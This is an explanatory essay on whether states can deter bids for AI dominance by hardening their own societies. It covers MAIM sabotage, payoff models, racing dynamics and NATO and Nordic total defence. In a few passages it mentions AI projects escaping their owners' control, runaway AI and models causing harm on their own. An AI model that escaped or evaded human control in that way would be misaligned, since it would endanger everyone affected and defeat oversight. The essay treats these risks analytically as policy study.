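# Denying the payoff of AI dominance through defensive resilience

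## What it means to deny the payoff of an AI lead

Denying the payoff of an AI lead is a strategy for a state that fears a rival's advantage in artificial intelligence. The state leaves the rival's AI programme alone and strengthens its own defences against what the rival might do with AI. This means protecting computer networks, public health, supplies, nuclear forces, and the ability of ordinary institutions to keep working through a crisis. If the defences work, the rival gains less from its lead and may want it less. The reasoning comes from Cold War theories of deterrence. Most of the writing that applies it to AI dates from 2025 and 2026, and there is no public record yet of a government giving up a bid for AI dominance because its rival was well defended. The case for the strategy therefore rests on argument and older examples.

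An AI lead is an advantage in AI capability that one state holds over another and could turn into power. The leading state holds or seeks the lead, and the defending state is the one it could use the lead against. The payoff is whatever the leading state gains from the lead, such as military superiority, the power to coerce, or economic growth. Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to resist an attack, keep working under it, and recover from it.

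### Why a lead might be decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps, one of which it calls the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, once AI systems can do most or all of the work of AI research, the speed of progress depends on how good the best existing systems are, and the supply of human experts matters much less. A state that reaches this point slightly ahead of its rivals improves its systems faster than they do, so its lead keeps widening. It then applies those systems to weapons and industry, until it can neutralise an opponent's defences quickly and with little loss to itself.

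Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) illustrate the first step in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They suppose that an AI does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Even if all these copies sped up the field only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. These figures are hypothetical, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that coding agents' current role in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of such a loop.

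The chain ends in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state or coalition could resist its holder. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote his definition of it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, distinguishes this from an "overwhelming" advantage. A state with a decisive advantage is almost certain to get what it wants from any adversary, and a state with an overwhelming one can also do so with almost no losses or expense. The defending state therefore has a good deal of room to deny an overwhelming advantage, because a few surviving warheads or a long fight can increase the winner's losses and expenses even if they don't change who wins.

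Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from "strategic monopoly". A country would gain subnuclear dominance if, for example, it used an AI-built cyberweapon to wreck a rival's infrastructure while the rival's nuclear forces stayed intact. A strategic monopoly would require neutralising those forces too, for instance with sensors that reveal every submarine or a missile defence that stops any retaliatory strike.

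Nobody knows whether a lead would get that far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the dominance view seems to assume some level of AI that lets its owner beat everyone below it, including a rival only one step behind. The advantage may instead depend on the size of the gap. For example, AI at level 30 might be decisive against a rival at level 15 but not against one at 29. Wide gaps are also hard to keep, since the rival can steal models or copy them by training on their outputs. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who add that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change anything. One of these sceptics, the political scientist James Fearon, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

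A fast enough research loop might outpace a state's defenses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the same loop raises the odds that its owner loses control of the AI, in which case no state holds the advantage. A bid for dominance can therefore fail, but that is little comfort to a defending state, which would also face the runaway AI.

Most of these doubts concern how far behind the opponent is and what countermeasures it has. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the opponent and how well it is defended, and the defending state can improve its defences.

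What governments believe about the payoff of an AI lead matters almost as much as the payoff itself. In exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith ran at the US research organisation RAND (*Infinite Potential*, 2025), participants who thought human-level AI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive government response. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make a government quick to strike in a crisis.

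### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by changing what it expects to happen if it does. Deterrence by punishment threatens the adversary with harm even if the act succeeds, while deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail.

Swan's book review *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* explains denial with a parked car. Cameras, anti-theft devices and an empty back seat leave a thief with less to gain, so the thief looks for an easier target. The prospect of prison deters through punishment. The empty seat most closely parallels denying the payoff of an AI lead, because the thief may well get the door open and still come away with nothing.

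The military example is a quick land grab. According to The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015), Russia's "jab and grab" incursions and China's creeping militarisation of maritime zones stayed below the threshold at which the United States would retaliate. Once the attacker holds a small strip of territory, the defender must either accept the loss or start a much larger war to reverse it, and the attacker can guess that the defender will choose the first. Troops and anti-tank weapons already on the strip can stop the grab on the first day, so deterrence doesn't depend on the attacker believing that the defender would escalate.

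Soldiers who would repel an attack can also discourage it, so *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) set out to join two ideas that strategists had kept apart. Deterrence works on an opponent's intentions, defence works on the attack itself, and denial does both. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) makes the same point about the power to deny in general. In the model in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019), money spent on denial disrupts the attacker's forces and raises the odds of repelling an attack more than proportionately, while money spent on punishment increases the attacker's civilian losses proportionately.

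### Denying the project and denying the payoff

A defending state can deny a rival either the AI project or its payoff. Denying the project means stopping or slowing the rival's AI development by sabotage or by withholding chips. Denying the payoff means letting the development run and making the results less useful against the defender. Both can deter by denial, because a rival expects to fail if it thinks saboteurs will ruin the training run in its data centre or its finished cyberweapons will achieve little against the defender's networks, hospitals and ports.

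The best-known plan for denying the project is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. They argue that no great power will wait while a rival races towards superintelligence, because the rival might dominate everyone or lose control of what it has built. Other states will disable the project first. They could escalate from espionage to covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. If every state knows that the others can do this, a bid for monopoly is pointless, much as a nuclear first strike is pointless against an enemy who can still retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this stand-off already exists by default, since data centres are hard to protect. Delaney divides the plan into three claims and gives each an approximate probability: China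 would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70 per cent), it would attack the project to prevent that (60 per cent), and the United States would back down (60 per cent). The chance that all three hold is roughly one in four. Critics, including Mazarr in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubt that anyone would believe the threat.

Withholding chips is also a way to deny a rival the AI project itself. A state that is already ahead may withhold them to stay ahead, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe slowing competitors as one of the two priorities that follow from a policy of racing. The chip controls in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by contrast, are aimed mainly at terrorists and small pariah states.

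Denying the payoff of an AI lead requires less of the rival and more of the defending state. The leading state keeps its models and may grow rich or cure diseases with them, but its power over others shrinks. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes what a country can take or keep by strength from what it must bargain for by making the other side prefer to give way. A leading state might hope to gain both kinds of things. Effective defences make it harder to take things by force, and a society that can absorb harm has less reason to give in to threats.

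Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the race with a small table of payoffs, which also shows where defences would have an effect. Each figure is what one state gets, given its own choice and its rival's, and already accounts for the dangers of a hurried race.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 1 |

On these figures, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the 4 to a 3, on the ground that a lone racer may never reach a decisive advantage, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. Defences could go further by pushing the lone racer's payoff below 3 and raising the 0 that a state gets for holding back while its rival races, since the racer could do less to it. If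 that 0 rises above 1, holding back becomes the better choice even against a rival who races. The figures show only an order of preference, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn, and they can't be used to determine whether real defences would change the payoffs that much.

### Borderline cases

Some measures are hard to classify. A useful test is whether a measure would make the AI lead worth less even if the lead stayed the same size.

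A state can harden its data centres by burying them, scattering them or guarding them against intruders. This denies the payoff of an AI lead if the state is defending itself and its grid operators and cyber defenders depend on those data centres, because the leading state's AI then achieves less against them, however wide the lead. But if the state is using the data centres to train its next frontier model, hardening protects its bid for the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with this second case when they recommend formal understandings against fortifying large data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. Delaney likewise lists hardened data centres among the policies for people who would rather see the United States race than give in to sabotage.

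Mazarr, on the other hand, counts hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure as resilience, along with protecting critical infrastructure and training the population. But a trained population and a protected grid reduce the value of a rival's lead, while hardened AI infrastructure mostly shields a state's own AI programme. An outside observer who sees only a new bunker cannot easily tell which purpose it serves.

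Theft is harder to classify. Suppose the defending state steals the leader's model and uses it to find and repair flaws in its own software. The repairs deny the payoff, and the theft has stopped nothing, because the leader still has its model. Yet the thief has broken into the rival's project and now has a tool that can attack as well as defend. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the same rung of its ladder as covert attacks on training runs, so the victim may well treat the theft as sabotage. Such a theft is a realistic possibility. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three of five security levels, too low to keep out a determined state.

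It seems best to judge the repairs and the theft separately. The repairs would keep helping even if the lead stayed wide, at least until the leader's next model found flaws that the stolen one had missed. The theft is a way of catching up, and it may not succeed because, as Delaney notes, a state short of chips might be unable to compete even if it had the same model.

A state that matches the leader's AI, by whatever route, also leaves the leader with nothing to exploit. But this removes the lead, so the assumption that the lead stays the same size no longer holds. Parity denies the payoff only while it lasts. It also requires the defending state to join the race that denial was meant to make less attractive, and many states could not compete at all.

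### Retaliation, parity and arms control

Resilience and parity both leave a state less exposed, but *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats them as separate sources of strength. In its scenarios about the cost of AI accidents, even a modest advantage in resilience could grow over time into a decisive competitive edge. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) comes closer to a pure strategy of denial, since it proposes neither winning the race to human-level AI nor slowing it. But only half of its plan, developing means to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, makes the rival's lead less useful. The other half, a more resilient American AI sector, protects the American programme.

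Retaliation is deterrence by punishment, and a state can practise it without defending its cities. FAI's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes mutual assured destruction as a doctrine in which each side holds back because enough of the other's nuclear weapons would survive a first strike to make a devastating reply nearly certain. Only the weapons need to be resilient. The editor who introduced a reprint of Wohlstetter (1959), *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, wrote that a country must base its deterrent on what it would have left after an attack. Hidden submarines and hardened silos therefore deny a leading state one payoff, a disarming strike, and the warheads they protect threaten punishment.

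Mazarr models his whole programme of resilience on guaranteed retaliation, which conflates the two. A country can prepare to keep its water clean and its banks open under attack, or neglect to, whether or not it has nuclear weapons.

Arms control limits the project by consent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to support the view that a mutual moratorium on superintelligence need not go against a state's own interest, but states have no reliable way to verify such an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss voluntary moratoriums for that reason, arguing that each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. A state can repair the software in its power stations without its rival's agreement, and the repairs still protect it if the rival cheats.

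## The argument that resilience deters

Hardening a power grid or stocking vaccines helps a defending state to survive an attack even if it deters nobody. The claim that such measures would also discourage a rival from seeking an AI lead goes further, and it rests on four premises:

1. A state seeks an AI lead partly because it expects to coerce other states with it.
2. Defences in those other states make the coercion less likely to work.
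3. The state seeking the lead sees that the coercion is less likely to work.
4. It weighs the costs of the bid against the gains, and holds back if the costs are larger.

Even if all four are true, the state drops its bid only if the hope of coercion was what made the bid worthwhile.

### Objections and replies

Governments want advanced AI for many reasons besides coercion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do a broad range of important tasks as well as people or better. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND sorts the powers that enthusiasts expect from AGI into four groups: offensive military and cyber power, defences strong enough to stop a nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. Growth would be worth having even for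 a government that never threatened anyone. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when an early lead in AGI would turn into lasting economic dominance, and a government that hopes for such dominance has a reason to race that no foreign cyber defence removes. Companies may also push ahead without any government deciding to bid for dominance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) suggests that states may let firms carry on because they fear that interfering would spoil their own chance of winning. The premise still holds, because it requires only that coercion be part of the motive, but the smaller that part is, the less defences can achieve.

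A large enough lead might make defences useless. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that turn out millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He predicts that within a few years older militaries would have no hope against such a state, even if they had nuclear weapons. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, objects to such predictions. If we may imagine any power that physics allows, he argues, we will always find one that no defence can stop, and the only sensible policy would then be to destroy all AI work everywhere. He thinks it more useful to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not foresee a general's line of attack if the general chose it in private by tossing a coin.

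Fearon's limits help a defender somewhat, but they don't prove that a hospital network would hold out against a much better hacker. Mueller also warns, in discussing how to protect AI facilities, that an attacker can choose whichever weak points the defender has left. A whole society has far more weak points than a data centre. But a coercer must use them to do or threaten enough damage to make a government give in, and a society that repairs things quickly can leave some targets unguarded.

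The rival may also not notice the defences, or not believe they work. A leader who expects next year's model to break any defence won't be deterred by this year's, and the defender can't simply publish its security plans, because they would show where it is weak. Defences do have an advantage over threats in that the defender builds them in advance, so the rival only has to judge whether they work, not whether the defender would keep its word in a crisis.

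The premise about weighing costs and gains looks the safest of the four, since it doesn't require leaders to be perfectly rational. However, MIRI points out that superintelligence is unlike anything leaders have faced, and that fear or ambition could push them into risks they would normally refuse. But it also notes that many governments dislike risk and might pass up a gamble with a high chance of failure even if its average outcome was favourable.

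Mueller raises the harder problem that a low chance of success deters an attacker only if the attacker loses something by trying. Some attacks on AI targets involve very little loss, and the same is true of many cyberattacks on a society. Open coercion is riskier than hacking, because the victim has to know who is making the demand and may hit back. But a leading state could keep up low-risk, deniable pressure for years, so good defences probably have to be combined with some way of making the attacker lose something with each attempt.

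### A worked example

A mathematical model of the AGI race from RAND treats the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks. A simpler formula is enough to show where defences enter the decision. Suppose that a state bids for an AI lead if

G + p × max(0, qV − K) > C

G is what the state gains from the bid apart from coercion, and C is what the bid costs. The bid secures a lead with probability p, and coercion then works with probability q. V is what the state gains if coercion succeeds, and K is the cost of attempting it. The "max" term means that a state with a lead won't attempt coercion if it expects a net loss from doing so.

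Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100, K is 40, p is 0.3 and C is 10, and at first that AI has no value apart from coercion, so G is 0. If defences are weak and q is 0.9, coercion is worth 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50 on average to a state that has the lead. With a 30 per cent chance of gaining the lead, the bid is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is more than C, so the state bids. If better defences cut q to 0.3, coercion is worth 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10 on average. The state wouldn't try it even with the lead, so the bid is worth nothing and the state stays out.

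If AI is also worth 20 for growth and medicine, the state bids however good the defences are, because 20 already exceeds 10. The defences still protect their owner, since coercion remains a net loss, but they don't affect the race.

| Other value of the bid (G) | Chance that coercion works (q) | Cost of coercion (K) | Value of the bid, against a cost of 10 | Does the state bid? | Would it coerce if it had the lead? |
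|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 40 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 0.3 | 40 | 0 | No | No |
| 20 | 0.3 | 40 | 20 | Yes | No |
| 0 | 0.6 | 40 | 6 | No | Yes |
| 0 | 0.3 | 5 | 7.5 | No | Yes |

Deterring a state from using an AI lead is therefore different from deterring it from pursuing one, and either can happen without the other. With G at 0 and K at 40, the bid is no longer worthwhile once q falls to about 0.73, while coercion by a state that already has the lead remains worthwhile until q falls to 0.4. Moderate defences could thus discourage a bid but fail to deter a state that gained its lead some other way, for instance through a company's unexpected breakthrough. The table also shows Mueller's problem of cheap attacks. If coercion costs only 5, the defender has to push q down to 0.05 to deter a leading state.

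When G is larger than C, no level of defence stops the bid. This seems the more realistic case, given how much AI is worth to an economy. But a state can develop AI at an ordinary pace and still enjoy much of the growth, so G should count only what the rush for a lead adds. If the rush adds 5 rather than 20, the bid is worth 20 against weak defences and 5 against strong ones, and the outcome again depends on the defences. How much a rush adds is hard to estimate, so a government would be unwise to count on its defences to stop a rival's programme. Frelinger and Mueller avoid this difficulty by trying to deter conflict fuelled by AI instead of the race itself.

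### Resilient Equilibrium

Michael Mazarr of RAND has turned the general idea into a programme for the United States and China, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** Both countries would formally promise not to attack the other's AI development. They could work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and each would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that look like an attempt to subjugate the other.
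- **Intelligence and awareness.** The United States would learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere. It would also build the means to detect misuse and loss of control, and to trace attacks to their source.
- **Continued investment.** The United States would keep developing and applying AI so that it never falls decisively behind, because a country in that position might take desperate steps.
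- **Resilience across society.** Mazarr calls this the centrepiece. Besides protecting AI facilities, it covers critical infrastructure, much stronger cybersecurity, training for the population, disaster recovery, practice at running systems in a degraded state, and work on keeping AI under control.

The programme depends on a forecast about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through a thousand small steps, over a longer period than some enthusiasts suggest, so that no single moment offers anyone absolute hegemony. He also expects progress to be uneven, because biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for raw intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even where AI does help, he expects countries to need years to validate discoveries and manufacture products. He thinks researchers will also need new methods and more varied computing systems, which makes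 a uniform leap even less likely. The dangers he expects are separate incidents that grow more serious over time, such as a lethal pathogen, an attack on infrastructure, or a model that causes harm on its own. He thinks few of the deliberate attacks would come from great powers.

He bases his criticism of MAIM and its threats of sabotage on this forecast. Much of it repeats *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an earlier commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. A state that reached superintelligence before an attack could also prevent it. Mazarr also thinks the doctrine gets the Cold War backwards. Peace held then because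 neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM bases stability on a standing threat of first strikes.

Mazarr's alternative is a more modest way of deterring bids for dominance than it looks. Only the resilience element denies a rival the payoff of its lead. Promises of restraint reassure the rival, and continued investment aims at something close to parity. If the United States and China lived peacefully under all four elements, nobody could tell how much resilience had contributed. The need for deterrence also depends on how AI develops. If progress is gradual, defenders have time to adapt, but a bid for total dominance is unlikely to succeed anyway. If progress is sudden, deterrence matters far more and defenders have much less time. Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold could change his conclusions, and that leaders who believe in one might act as if it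 existed. He thinks neither the American nor the Chinese leadership currently believes in one.

### The case for threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM against critics like these in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect a decisive lead to come from what they call an "intelligence recursion", a loop in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. Wildeford and Delaney had doubted this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, noting that China stayed about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. A defender of MAIM replied under their article that six months means little by itself, because a short delay becomes a very large gap in capability if research speeds up enough.

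Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if the recursion happens, states will want to sabotage one another's projects whether or not anyone has a doctrine for it. No assurance from Washington would persuade Moscow that an American superintelligence was harmless. The race itself therefore creates the danger of premature or mistaken attacks, and MAIM reduces that danger through escalation steps that both sides understand, talks about which projects are intolerable, and inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage is useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the work, and it would reveal its intentions if it rejected every offer to negotiate.

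Sabotage can change parts of the bidder's calculation that defences don't affect. In the invented example, a state with G at 20 bids whatever the defences, because the bid costs it only 10. If the threat of sabotage forced it to spend another 15 on guards and backup sites, the bid would cost 25. The state would then bid only against weak defences, where the hope of coercion raises the bid's worth from 20 to 35. Sabotage could also stop a project that was about to escape its owner's control. Hendrycks and Khoja consider loss of control a serious risk of any recursion, and a neighbour's defences don't stop the recursion itself. However, the formula leaves out the main drawback of the threat, which is that one state may have to attack another to carry it out.

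MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawn partly from Mazarr's earlier work. The same conditions give a rough test of defences against coercion.

| Condition | Threats of sabotage, as MIRI judges them | Defences against coercion |
|---|---|---|
| The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing a red line | Doubtful, because AI research becomes automated bit by bit | The unwanted action is coercion, so AI development needs no red line |
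| The deterrer can monitor the line | Doubtful from abroad | Easy for open demands, hard for covert attacks |
| The deterrer can communicate the line clearly | Doubtful | Less important, since defences work without a warning |
| The deterrer is able to act | Sabotage would probably only delay the project | Depends on how good the defences are |
| The deterrer is willing to act | Uncertain for open attacks | Mostly settled once it has paid for the defences |
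| The threat outweighs what the rival would gain | Probably not, if the prize is world dominance | Only where coercion makes up most of the gain |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain | Uncertain for the same reasons |

MIRI doubts the power of sabotage partly because of past experience. The Stuxnet worm, sabotage software aimed at uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises on superintelligence, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them but did not stop them. MIRI calls this a limited sample. MIRI would move the red line back to things that outsiders can see, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, to stop advanced AI well before the dangerous stage.

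Defences do better than MAIM on the conditions about red lines and will, but no better on the size of the gain, where they also fell short in the worked example. Hendrycks and Khoja deny that precise red lines matter so much. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying what would count, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. This is some evidence for their view, but rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Monitoring is a harder problem for MAIM. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow one another's progress than the plan's designers admit. Defences don't depend on knowing how far a rival's laboratory has got, although a defender still needs some idea of which attacks to prepare for.

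### Fear of coming second

Resilience might also slow a race by making states less afraid of losing it. A government that expects a rival with an AI lead to dictate terms to it has a strong reason to gain that lead first. If it could live tolerably as the weaker party, it could risk going more slowly. This effect depends on the state's own defences, whereas a state seeking dominance gives up hope of coercion because of its targets' defences.

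*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models part of this as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so a lower safety level helps it win. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

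A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest version nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose that one of n equally cautious teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against this, it makes a disaster slightly more likely in the one race out of n that it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is more than 1. Less enmity therefore means more caution. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for two teams with μ at 1:

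| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. They don't discuss resilience, so its connection to enmity is an inference. If a rival's victory is bad partly because the rival could then coerce the loser, a state that can resist coercion has less to lose, and its enmity (e) should be lower. Other sources of enmity, such as injured pride or hatred of the rival's political system, would remain.

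Teams in the model also cannot stay out of the race, so although a lower e makes them more careful, the model cannot show whether it would lead any of them to stop. If resilience makes a disaster less harmful, raising its value from 0 to d, the same reasoning gives a safety level of μ(1 − d)/(en), and the teams take more risks because an accident hurts them less. If a society became half as vulnerable both to a rival's victory and to an AI accident, accidents would happen just as often but do less harm.

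Armstrong and colleagues also find that risk is lowest when the teams are ignorant, whereas Mazarr wants states to learn as much as possible about each other's programmes. Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, sides with Mazarr. She argues that the main danger lies in a long, murky period before AGI in which states misjudge one another. Armstrong and colleagues study corner-cutting, while Kreps studies miscalculation between governments, so a policy of openness might well reduce miscalculation but worsen corner-cutting.

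Resilience may also reduce the fear of economic defeat. Jackson compares the race to AGI to a sprint, followed by a marathon in which countries put the technology to use. In Jackson's hypothetical scenarios, a country that lost the sprint could overtake the winner by managing accidents and misuse better. The scenarios assume that AI accidents are frequent and expensive but not catastrophic, and that the winner of the sprint doesn't use its head start to hold the others back.

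The worked example can include fear as part of G. Suppose that 8 of the 20 comes from growth and 12 from fear of what a rival would do with a lead. If the state's defences cut the 12 to 1, G falls to 9, which is less than the cost of the bid. The state then stays out, provided that the other side's defences keep coercion unprofitable. If they don't, and q is still 0.9, the hope of coercion adds 15 and the state bids. On these numbers, both sides need defences to stop the bid. American resilience could reduce American fear and China's hope of coercing the United States, but it would not reduce China's own fear of being coerced, and would increase it if China took the defences for preparation to attack. Only China's own defences, or American restraint that China believed in, could reduce that fear.

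## Total defence in NATO and the Nordic countries

The Nordic countries have long prepared both civilian and military life for war and crisis, a policy they call total defence. NATO has a similar policy, which it calls resilience and claims helps to deter attack. Both policies are older and better funded than anything designed to counter a rival's lead in AI, and Russia's war on Ukraine has shown what resilience can do under attack.

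### NATO's requirements

The policy goes back to Article 3 of the 1949 treaty, in which members promise to maintain and develop their "individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack". This article covers what each member does before an attack, whereas the better-known Article 5 covers how allies help a member that has been attacked.

The promise matters more now because armies have come to depend on private companies, so an attacker could stall an army by disabling its suppliers. During the Cold War, governments owned many of the railways, ports, airfields and power grids and could hand them to NATO in a crisis. Afterwards they invested less in civil preparedness and bought more from the market. According to NATO's *Resilience, civil preparedness and Article 3* (2024), civilian assets now provide around 90 per cent of the transport for large military operations, and commercial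 operators carry over 70 per cent of the satellite communications used for defence. Around 75 per cent of what a host country supplies to visiting allied troops comes from local businesses.

At a summit in Warsaw in 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO's leaders agreed seven baseline requirements against which members can measure themselves:

1. continuity of government and critical government services
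2. resilient energy supplies
3. the ability to deal with uncontrolled movements of people
4. resilient food and water resources
5. the ability to deal with mass casualties and health crises
6. resilient civil communications
7. resilient transport

The headings were public from the start, but The Brussels Times' *NATO sets out resilience plan to safeguard crucial services during crises* reports that NATO first published the requirements in September 2026. According to the Polish Portal Obronny's *Cywilne przygotowania do obrony. Siedem wymagań NATO*, governments should plan under the new edition for an influx of more than 2 per cent of their population, or roughly 750,000 people for Poland. They should also decide in advance whether military columns or evacuation buses cross a bridge first when both need it, and use laws or contracts to bind the private owners of infrastructure.

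Members also agreed at The Hague in 2025 to raise defence spending to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* sets aside at least 3.5 per cent for core military needs and allows members to count up to 1.5 per cent for protecting infrastructure and networks, civil preparedness, innovation and the arms industry. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicts that 17 members will meet the 1.5 per cent guideline in 2026, but only five will meet the 3.5 per cent one.

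That is less impressive than it sounds, because a government can count a road bridge that tanks might use or a subsidy to an arms factory. RUSI's *Sustainability for Resilience* (2026) warns that without clear rules the money could be lost to bureaucracy. An Atlantic Council analysis points out that analysts can count soldiers and weapons, but there is no official threshold for calling a country resilient. A rival will learn little from a NATO member's budget about how well the country would withstand an attack.

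### Finland

Finland fought off an attempted Soviet invasion in the Second World War and has prepared for another war ever since. Its National Emergency Supply Agency has just over 100 employees. Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness* reports emergency stocks of nine months' worth of grain and five months' worth of oil products, along with fertiliser, animal feed and medical supplies. Private companies own most of the warehouses, whose locations are secret. The law also requires many firms to keep reserves of the materials they need.

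A fee on electricity pays for most of this. According to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding* page, the fee should raise about €66 million in 2026, or around €12 per inhabitant, and a new law will increase the fee. The full cost is higher because this figure excludes company spending on their own reserves and property owners' spending on shelters.

Companies also do much of the planning. The authorities regard 1,500 firms as critical, according to the Confederation of Finnish Industries' *Eighty years of comprehensive resilience and security of supply*. These firms cooperate through about thirty groups called pools, such as the finance pool, which works on keeping payments and banking services running. The National Emergency Supply Agency has also given businesses a scenario of military attack, written with the armed forces and the national cyber security centre, so that a power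 company and a food distributor prepare for the same emergency. It circulated the scenario confidentially among the critical firms before releasing it to all businesses. The agency's *Overall situational picture of security of supply 16 December 2025* (2025) judged that most of these firms and pools could function well, although conditions varied considerably between companies.

Finnish law has required shelters under blocks of flats and offices since the 1950s. The government counted 50,500 of them after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them* (2023). An article from the Finnish standards body SFS had put the number at about 54,000 a year earlier. The shelters have room for 4.8 million people in a country of 5.5 million. In peacetime people use them for storage or sport, but owners must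 be able to clear and equip them within 72 hours. A study of 245 inspection records, described by IEU Monitoring, found a small number of shelters that would miss the deadline, including one with a sewer valve that could not have been repaired in time. The study often traced poor maintenance to negligence.

Finland has kept conscription and can mobilise a wartime force of about 280,000 from a reserve of roughly 870,000 trained people. Its shelters and grain stocks also help with mobilisation, because reservists are more likely to leave home for the front if their families have food and somewhere to go.

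### Sweden

Sweden built a similar system during the Cold War, dismantled much of it afterwards, and resumed planning in 2015. GPPi's *Strengthening Resilience Across NATO* (2026) lists the revival among the ambitious programmes that governments have launched since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Some of the old system survived. Krisinformation.se's *Civil defence shelter* counts about 64,000 shelters with space for around seven million people, or about two-thirds of the population, and owners must have them ready within two days of a heightened alert. Their design dates from an era of bombs and missiles. *Good to know about civil defence shelters*, from the Swedish civil defence agency MCF, says they protect against shockwaves, bomb fragments and the blast and heat of a nuclear weapon, and protect better than other spaces against fallout and gas. People should be able to stay for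 at least three days, but they have to bring their own food.

Other parts are new. The Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in January 2022, identifies and counters foreign disinformation aimed at Sweden. In late 2024 the government sent every household a new edition of a brochure on crisis and war. It gives advice on water and heating, and warns that any report that Sweden has stopped resisting is false. The warning is meant to make it harder for an enemy to end a war quickly by persuading Swedes that their government has given up. In 2020 Sweden held its first national total-defence exercise in more than thirty years, though the pandemic curtailed it.

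### How resilience is supposed to deter

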